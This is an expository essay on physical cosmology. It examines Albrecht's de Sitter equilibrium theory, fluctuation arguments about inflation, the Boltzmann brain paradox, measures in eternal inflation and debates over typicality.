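Aguirre, Carroll and Johnson (2011), in *Out of equilibrium*, raised a different challenge, based on the general theory of fluctuations. They argued that the most likely way into a low-entropy state is the time-reverse of the most likely way out. If the laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, every history that leads into a state has exactly one mirror image that leads out of the time-reversed state. An ice cube that forms by chance in a glass of water should therefore form gradually, like a film of a melting ice cube played backwards.

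Aguirre and colleagues' main example is a grand piano in a perfectly sealed box. It would decay over about 10^35 years as its strings snapped, its wood broke up and its atoms turned into photons and neutrinos. After an immense wait, a piano would form again, most likely as slowly as it had decayed. Atoms would form first, then splinters, then a battered piano whose broken strings would rejoin. They also simulated a field that moves randomly around its equilibrium value in de Sitter space. In 629 of 500,000 runs, the field reached a chosen value far from equilibrium, and its average path to that value closely matched the reverse of its average path back.

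Later in the paper, they applied this reasoning to the start of inflation by the Coleman–De Luccia process. Matter first gathers out of empty space. Cosmic history then runs backwards, with the universe contracting and heating up until its radiation pushes the inflaton up to a high energy. A small bubble of ordinary space remains, then disappears by tunnelling and leaves an inflating region. Almost any other fluctuation inside the horizon is exponentially more likely than this sequence.

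Aguirre and colleagues listed the wormhole process as one way to avoid this, based on the idea that "inflation is cheap". But they found the process hard to fit into their scheme, which defines the system as whatever a single observer can see and influence. An observer in the old space could probably never enter the new region, so it is unclear which system the probabilities would describe. They concluded that one of the basic assumptions probably has to be abandoned: a fixed set of states, equilibrium, equal weight for each microstate, or unitarity.

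Albrecht had discussed a version of this problem in 2009. The eventual decay of our universe into de Sitter space, played in reverse, is a universe that emerges from de Sitter space and contracts. According to his theory, such a universe should emerge far more often if it will contract all the way back to inflation than if it will contract to a Big Bang without inflation, even though the two cases should look the same as they emerge.

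He agreed that it is hard to see how the odds could differ so much, but pointed out that the same puzzle arises with a box of gas. The gas will turn into a gold watch far less often than into a pile of dirt, although both look much the same as they finish dissolving back into gas.

The analogy shows that the odds of a fluctuation need not be visible at its edges. But a watch is rarer than dirt because far fewer arrangements of atoms make a watch. The same kind of counting, applied to particles and fields, makes a Big Bang that began with inflation rarer than one that did not. So the analogy removes an objection to Albrecht's result but doesn't give a reason to believe it.

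Albrecht also considered the apparent asymmetry of the process, which starts with sudden tunnelling and ends with slow dissolution. He compared it to a box of gas divided by a barrier that particles can cross only by tunnelling. When a particle hits the barrier, part of its wave goes through and the rest bounces back. The reverse looks bizarre because two matching waves have to arrive from opposite sides and merge into one, but in equilibrium it happens just as often.

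Critics can similarly object that the wormhole process moves from de Sitter space to inflation much faster than detailed balance allows. Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin replied that no fundamental principle requires detailed balance, and that decays into anti-de Sitter space violate it. Their reply suits their multiverse, where regions can collapse and be lost for good, but it helps Albrecht less because nothing is ever lost from a finite system in equilibrium. He needs the wormhole process and its reverse to occur equally often, as his comparison with the barrier implies.

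### Two toy models

In 2014, Albrecht conceded that his preferred fluctuation looks finely tuned when described in terms of particles and fields, and that it seems much less likely than a Big Bang without inflation. He suggested that particles and fields may be the wrong things to count, and used two simple tables of numbers to show how counting something else could help.

The first table represents an ordinary system in equilibrium. It has 95 microstates, which the system visits in order for equal times. An observer sees only a coarse label from 1 to 6, where 1 means equilibrium and 6 is the furthest from it. The system makes four small excursions, which go up to 3 and back, and one large excursion, which goes up to 6 and back. Four of the six 3s occur in small excursions, so an observer who sees a 3 is probably in one. The small excursions stand for Boltzmann brains and the large one for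 a universe with a real history.

The second table adds a deeper level of 95 states, which the system steps through evenly. Each corresponds to one of the old microstates or, in some cases, to nothing recognisable. Albrecht arranged the correspondence so that the large excursion appears three times and a small one only once. Six of the seven 3s now belong to a large excursion. The system no longer spends equal time in each old microstate, so counting them gives the wrong odds, although counting the deeper states still works.

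| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| States visited equally | 95 microstates | 95 deeper states |
| Small excursions | 4 | 1 |
| Large excursions | 1 | 3 |
| Share of 3s in a large excursion | 2 of 6 | 6 of 7 |

This refutes the claim that no finite system in equilibrium could favour large fluctuations over small ones, but it does little more. Albrecht acknowledged that he chose the numbers by hand and could have produced any other odds in the same way. He had not found an everyday physical system that behaves as the second table describes, and could not name a fundamental theory with the required relation between its deeper states and ordinary particles. He hoped that the poorly understood physics of the de Sitter horizon might provide one. Without such a theory, the proposal avoids assuming a special beginning of the universe only by assuming this special relation.

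### Whether de Sitter space fluctuates at all

Both the 2002 and 2004 calculations assume that de Sitter space fluctuates. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argued in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) that it doesn't fluctuate if the underlying theory has infinitely many states.

They distinguished quantum uncertainty from change. A quantum system can lack a definite value for some quantity and still be in a state that never changes. Repeated measurements would give varying results, but measuring requires a device that is out of equilibrium and can keep a record. Empty de Sitter space contains no such device. It has a temperature in the sense that a detector would register heat if someone put one there.

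Our universe is not yet in this unchanging state, but in standard field theory it approaches that state quickly, because disturbances spread out past the horizon and never come back. A patch of space may produce a few Boltzmann brains before it settles, but none afterward. It doesn't tunnel up to inflation either, so the argument rules out both of the possibilities that Albrecht wanted to compare.

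In a finite system, by contrast, disturbances cannot escape permanently. Boddy and colleagues pictured the horizon as a surface that absorbs them and eventually sends them back. Unless the system starts in the exact vacuum state, it never settles into that state and keeps fluctuating and recurring. Their argument therefore does not apply to the finite system that Albrecht considers.

This answer requires Albrecht to assume horizon complementarity for the old space but relax it when the new space forms. He needs it for the old space because it is the main reason to think that de Sitter space has finitely many states, and without it there may be no fluctuations. But Dyson and colleagues relied on the same idea when they counted only the entropy inside the inflating patch, so keeping it for the new space would lead back to the 2002 result. The combination may be consistent, but he has not derived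 it from a theory of quantum gravity.

### Whether the cosmological constant is constant

De Sitter space is an equilibrium only if the cosmological constant never decays. If our vacuum could decay into one with zero energy, the full theory might have infinitely many states, and the argument of Boddy and colleagues would apply.

Recent observations have made it less certain that Λ is constant. In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration combined data from its survey of millions of galaxies with measurements of supernovae and the microwave background. The combined data favoured dark energy that weakens over time, by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on the set of supernovae. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery.

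Even a confirmed change would not by itself refute Albrecht. A changing field could exist alongside a true cosmological constant, and the universe would still end up as de Sitter space. His scheme fails if the energy of empty space eventually falls to zero or below.

The scheme also needs the other laws of physics to last extremely long. In separate work with Alberto Iglesias, Albrecht explored the idea that the laws are emergent and stable only for a limited period. The number of states in that picture is typically around e^(10^60) or e^(10^100), which is far too few for the laws to survive even one recurrence of a system with e^(10^120) states. Albrecht admitted that the two ideas seem to conflict deeply, but suggested that an empty equilibrium might not need very stable laws.

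In 2011, Albrecht argued that de Sitter equilibrium cosmology predicts a detectable curvature of space today. The amount depends on the present ratio of matter to dark energy and on the curvature of the bubble in which inflation began, but not on the energy scale of inflation. Data from the Planck satellite and galaxy surveys put curvature's share of the cosmic energy budget at 0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is consistent with exactly flat space. The theory does not fix the bubble's curvature, so this result limits that curvature but does not rule the theory out.

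## Boltzmann brains and what an observer should expect to see

Albrecht and Sorbo wanted more from inflation than a higher probability than the direct Big Bang. They wrote that it was the only idea they knew of that might resolve the Boltzmann brain paradox.

### From a lone room to a lone brain

Albrecht had already described the problem in his earlier essay on the arrow of time, using a room instead of a brain. Suppose we know only that we are sitting in a room that has existed for an hour. By far the most likely fluctuation that fits these facts is a room that forms alone in the middle of chaos, and the chaos destroys it as soon as the hour is up. A fluctuation that also produces the building, the city or the planet is much rarer, and it too would be surrounded by chaos.

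The 2004 paper reduces the room to its occupant, a single brain complete with memories of telescope images and satellite data.

The name "Boltzmann brain" was already in use before this paper, which probably helped to spread it, though later writers often trace the name to the paper itself. Albrecht and Sorbo wrote that the problem was "sometimes called" the Boltzmann's Brain paradox, and cited a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler for a discussion of it. Carroll credits Albrecht and Sorbo with taking Eddington's objection to its logical conclusion, and does not say who coined the name. Boltzmann's own connection with the paradox is doubtful. Albrecht wrote that it had worried Boltzmann, but Carroll thinks Boltzmann never noticed it.

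### The argument step by step

It isn't obvious why brains in the distant future should trouble anyone today. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The theory produces far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers. Among them are a vast number that share all of my memories and thoughts at this moment.
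2. Nothing I know distinguishes me from those brains, so I should consider myself equally likely to be any of them.
3. If the theory is true, I am therefore almost certainly a brain.
4. Nearly all such brains have no orderly surroundings, so my next experience, if I have one, should be incoherent.
5. My next experience is orderly, which is strong evidence against the theory.

The first step depends mostly on how long the universe lasts. Carroll considered a region the size of the observable universe and assumed a deliberately generous upper limit of 10^124 ordinary observers. Boltzmann brains form at a rate of about e^(−10^66), so if the region lasts only as long as our universe has so far, the expected number of brains is practically zero. If it lasts for a full recurrence time, the number is about e^(10^122). These numbers are so far apart that the exact definition of an observer makes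 little difference to the result.

The second step is the typicality assumption. Some physicists assume that we are typical of all observers, but De Simone and colleagues need only the weaker claim that we are typical of observers with exactly our evidence. That claim is easier to defend, but it creates a problem for the last step. Carroll imagines a sceptic who waits a second, checks that the microwave background is still there, and concludes that he is not a fluctuation. But in a universe dominated by fluctuations, nearly all the observers who remember making that check are fluctuations.

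Carroll therefore replaces the last step. If the theory is true, my knowledge of physics and the reasoning that led me to the theory probably came together by chance. So I can't believe the theory and also believe I have good grounds for it. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, and recommends giving it a probability of nearly zero before looking at any data.

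Don Page replied in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. A theory loses credibility when it makes our observations improbable, and most Boltzmann brains would see nothing as orderly as we do. Page had suggested in *Susskind's Challenge to the Hartle-Hawking No-Boundary Proposal and Possible Resolutions* (2006) that only about one observation in 2^1000 would contain a thousand orderly bits. But Page's reply compares us with brains whose experiences differ from ours, so it needs the stronger form of typicality.

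### A seed against a brain

The 2004 paper says that one inflating region contains many brains, which improves the odds for each, and that these brains come with bodies, other creatures, planets and a large universe. It doesn't calculate whether inflation is more likely than a lone brain.

The number of observers matters very little. If inflation stretches lengths by a factor of e^N, volume grows by e^(3N). In most models, N must be about 60, so volume grows by about e^180. Even Carroll's generous estimate of 10^124 observers is only about e^286. Multiplying a probability like e^(−10^65) by either factor barely changes it.

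Albrecht showed in 2009 that whether a seed is more likely than a brain depends instead on the seed's mass. Both are lumps of matter in de Sitter space, so the horizon-shrinkage rule applies to both, and the lighter one is more likely. The probability is about e^(−1.6×10^68) for a brain of one kilogram and about e^(−2×10^65) for Albrecht's seed of 1.3 grams, even after including the reduction from tunnelling.

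In an eternal de Sitter space, about e^(1.6×10^68) inflating universes therefore form for every kilogram-sized brain. If even a tiny fraction of those universes contain life, nearly all observers have a real past. A direct Big Bang has a probability of at most e^(−10^102.5), so lone brains would vastly outnumber the people it produced. Within this framework, the claim that inflation is needed is therefore correct, as long as the Farhi–Guth–Guven process is possible. If inflation can start only at the 2002 rate of about e^(−10^120), lone brains would outnumber observers with a real past even with inflation.

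The result also depends on the energy scale of inflation. In Albrecht's formula, the seed's mass quadruples each time that energy halves. He assumed 10^16 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). At about 4 × 10^14 GeV the seed would weigh a kilogram, and at lower energies the brain would be more likely. Albrecht called his condition "very easily met", but observations have set only an upper limit on the energy of inflation, and many models put it well below 10^14 GeV. The 2004 paper's two-milligram seed would stay under a kilogram down to near 10^11 GeV, because its mass grows more slowly as the energy falls.

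### Lighter observers

A human brain weighs more than a kilogram, but an observer might need much less mass. Carroll's estimate assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which weigh about one gram, less than Albrecht's seed.

| What forms | Mass | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest seed considered in 2004 | 6 micrograms | e^(−10^60) |
| Seed if the thin-wall approximation fails first | 2 milligrams | e^(−3×10^62) |
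| Carroll's smallest brain | 1 gram | e^(−1.6×10^65) |
| Albrecht's 2009 seed | 1.3 grams | e^(−2.1×10^65) |
| Human-sized brain | 1 kilogram | e^(−1.6×10^68) |

The difference of 0.3 grams makes Carroll's brain more likely than Albrecht's seed by a factor of about e^(5×10^64). Inflation could make up for this by creating more volume only if it stretched space by a factor of e more than 10^64 times. Carroll meant one gram only as a rough minimum, and nobody knows whether a one-gram brain could have experiences like ours, but the example shows how narrow Albrecht's margin is. The margin is much wider for the seeds in the 2004 paper, if seeds that light can tunnel at all.

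De Simone and colleagues looked for the lightest device that could do what a brain does. They estimated that it would need to store about 10^16 bits, then applied the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a system of a given size and energy can hold. This gives a maximum rate of about e^(−10^16), far higher than the rate for any seed in the table. But to reach that rate, the device would have to be nearly as large as the cosmic horizon, and something would have to stop the expansion of space from pulling it apart. In a vacuum like ours, a surrounding wall could do this only if its tension were about 10^−164 in Planck units. They knew of no realistic system that reaches the limit while storing enough information. A simpler model based on hot gas, which also can't think, gives a rate of at most e^(−10^21).

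Their rates for ordinary brains also look threatening at first. For a one-kilogram brain they give e^(−10^43), or e^(−10^51) if tidal forces are to leave the brain intact. But these figures are for hypothetical vacua whose horizons are one metre and 10^8 metres away. A smaller horizon is hotter, so brains form in it more easily. Our own horizon will be about 10^26 metres away, which changes the exponent to about 10^69. Page's estimate for a brain that forms from the heat of de Sitter space agrees. (The table has 10^68 because it rounds the de Sitter entropy down to 10^120.)

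### Brains that exist only for a moment

Page's other estimates are a more serious challenge. Quantum theory allows particles to appear briefly in the vacuum without a lasting supply of energy, and Page estimated the probability that a whole brain appears this way. The probability is about e^(−N), where N is roughly the brain's energy multiplied by the time it lasts, in units of the reduced Planck constant. If the brain lasts only as long as light takes to cross it, the probability is about e^(−10^42). If it lasts a tenth of a second, long enough for nerve signals to cross it, the probability is about e^(−10^50).

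Both kinds of brain are far more likely than any seed in the table, so if they count as observers, the 2009 estimate fails.

In *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum* (2010), Davenport and Olum took seriously the possibility that the vacuum contains Boltzmann brains. The vacuum is a single quantum state, and in one sense it contains no observers. But physicists can also write it as a superposition, a sum of many configurations, some of which contain a brain. Carroll does not count such brains because, as he and Boddy had argued, nothing happens in an unchanging state. He admits that others define "happening" more broadly. On their definition, brains are inevitable in almost any cosmology, even one with no cosmological constant.

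If a brain can draw its energy from the vacuum, though, perhaps a seed can too. A massless seed would give inflation a probability of about e^(−10^10), far higher than that of even the shortest-lived brain. But Albrecht came to treat the massless limit as a failure of the approximation, so he can't use it to answer Page unless he changes his mind. His simplest defence is Carroll's view that a vacuum fluctuation is not an observer.

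### Counting in an infinite universe

In Albrecht's finite system, one can compare Boltzmann brains with ordinary observers by comparing the rates at which they arise. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many of both, so their ratio depends on the order in which one counts them.

Page (2006), in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, used an analogy to show how the way we count experiences affects which kind is most common. Suppose people have a hundred years of mostly clear experiences and then trillions of years of mostly confused ones. Over any one life, confused experiences are far more common. But if the population grows fast enough, most people alive at any moment are young, so most experiences at that moment are clear. Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflation theory, had avoided the Boltzmann brain problem by counting observations at a single moment. Page thought it more natural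 to count all observations in one connected region. The problem then returns unless our vacuum decays within about 20 billion years. If it decays more slowly, space expands faster than the decay can remove it, and the expected number of brains is infinite.

Physicists call the choice of a counting rule the measure problem. De Simone and colleagues preferred to count everything that happens before space has expanded by a fixed factor, and then let that factor grow without limit. Under this rule, the number of Boltzmann brains per ordinary observer in a vacuum like ours is roughly the rate at which brains form divided by the rate at which the vacuum decays. *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* uses the same rule and finds that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains if the lightest possible brain weighs more than the Planck mass, about 20 micrograms.

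Other rules give different answers. One of the simplest counts everything up to a fixed time on a clock carried along with the expansion. It implies that humans should have evolved much earlier in cosmic history, when conditions were hostile to life. Cosmologists reject a rule if it gives results like this or makes Boltzmann brains dominate. That is a reasonable way to narrow the options, but a surviving rule's success is weak evidence that eternal inflation solves the paradox, because the rule was chosen partly for avoiding Boltzmann brains.

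### Whether to count at all

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, rejected the typicality assumption. Suppose that under one theory, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us, and under another, Jupiter is empty. If we must be typical of intelligent beings in the solar system, we can conclude without looking that Jupiter is probably empty. Hartle and Srednicki found this absurd and called the mistake the selection fallacy, because it assumes we were picked at random from all the humans and Jovians, when no such selection took place.

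They argued that we should ask only how probable it is, under a given theory, that at least one observer somewhere has our data. Brains with other experiences are then irrelevant, and so are extra copies of our own experience.

If they are right, there is no paradox for inflation to solve. But under the same rule, observations cannot settle Albrecht and Sorbo's comparison. In a universe that fluctuates forever, someone will have exactly our data whether inflation is common or rare, so our data are not evidence for either.

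Bousso, Freivogel and Yang pointed out in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) that this is a serious drawback. Any experiment has some small chance of giving a misleading result. If enough laboratories run it, one of them will get that result whichever theory is true. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, we therefore couldn't reject any theory without first knowing how many other laboratories exist, which "would put an end to experimental science".

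Page (2007) argued in *Typicality Defended* that the error is in the probabilities. A theory's probabilities for all the possible observations should add up to one, but under Hartle and Srednicki's rule they need not. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) makes a similar objection to Hartle and Srednicki's own example, a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. If there are many cycles of each colour, their formula makes it nearly certain that we exist and see red, and also nearly certain that we exist and see blue, which can't both be true.

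The 2024 paper then compares a theory in which all 1,000 cycles are red with a theory in which only one is. Someone who considered the theories equally likely and then sees red should lower the probability of the second to 1/1001. Under Hartle and Srednicki's formula, that probability stays at one half if every cycle is almost certain to contain an observer.

Carroll's position lies between these views, and I find it the most convincing. He agrees that we can't infer anything about Jupiter from our own existence, because we already know that we are not Jovians. But where several observers share all of our evidence, he thinks we should treat ourselves as equally likely to be any of them. Assuming that we are among the ordinary ones would rely on a fact that none of these observers can check. Boltzmann brains therefore remain a problem on his view, but the absurd conclusion about Jupiter doesn't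 follow.

Carroll's argument rules out any theory in which fluctuations dominate, but inflation is not the only way to pass his test. The vacuum might decay before brains form, or de Sitter space might not fluctuate at all. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the argument as a useful tool for ruling out cosmological models that otherwise agree with observation. Used that way, it counts against Albrecht's finite de Sitter system if seeds are too heavy, but it doesn't support inflation elsewhere.

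Two papers from 2024 question an earlier part of the reasoning. In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument that you are a Boltzmann brain*, Carlo Rovelli and David Wolpert objected that the argument uses only part of our evidence. They said it relies on records of past experiments to establish the laws of physics, then treats the same records as probable accidents. In *Boltzmann Bridges*, they and Jordan Scharnhorst calculated that the expected history of entropy changes drastically if we fix its value both now and at one time in the past, instead of only now.

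This helps anyone who can justify assuming that entropy was low in the distant past. That assumption is harder to justify in Albrecht's theory, because every low-entropy beginning is a chance event whose probability has to come from the theory. Albrecht does take an arrow of time as given, but a brain that forms by fluctuation and then dissolves has one too, so he still needs inflation to be a more likely fluctuation than a brain.
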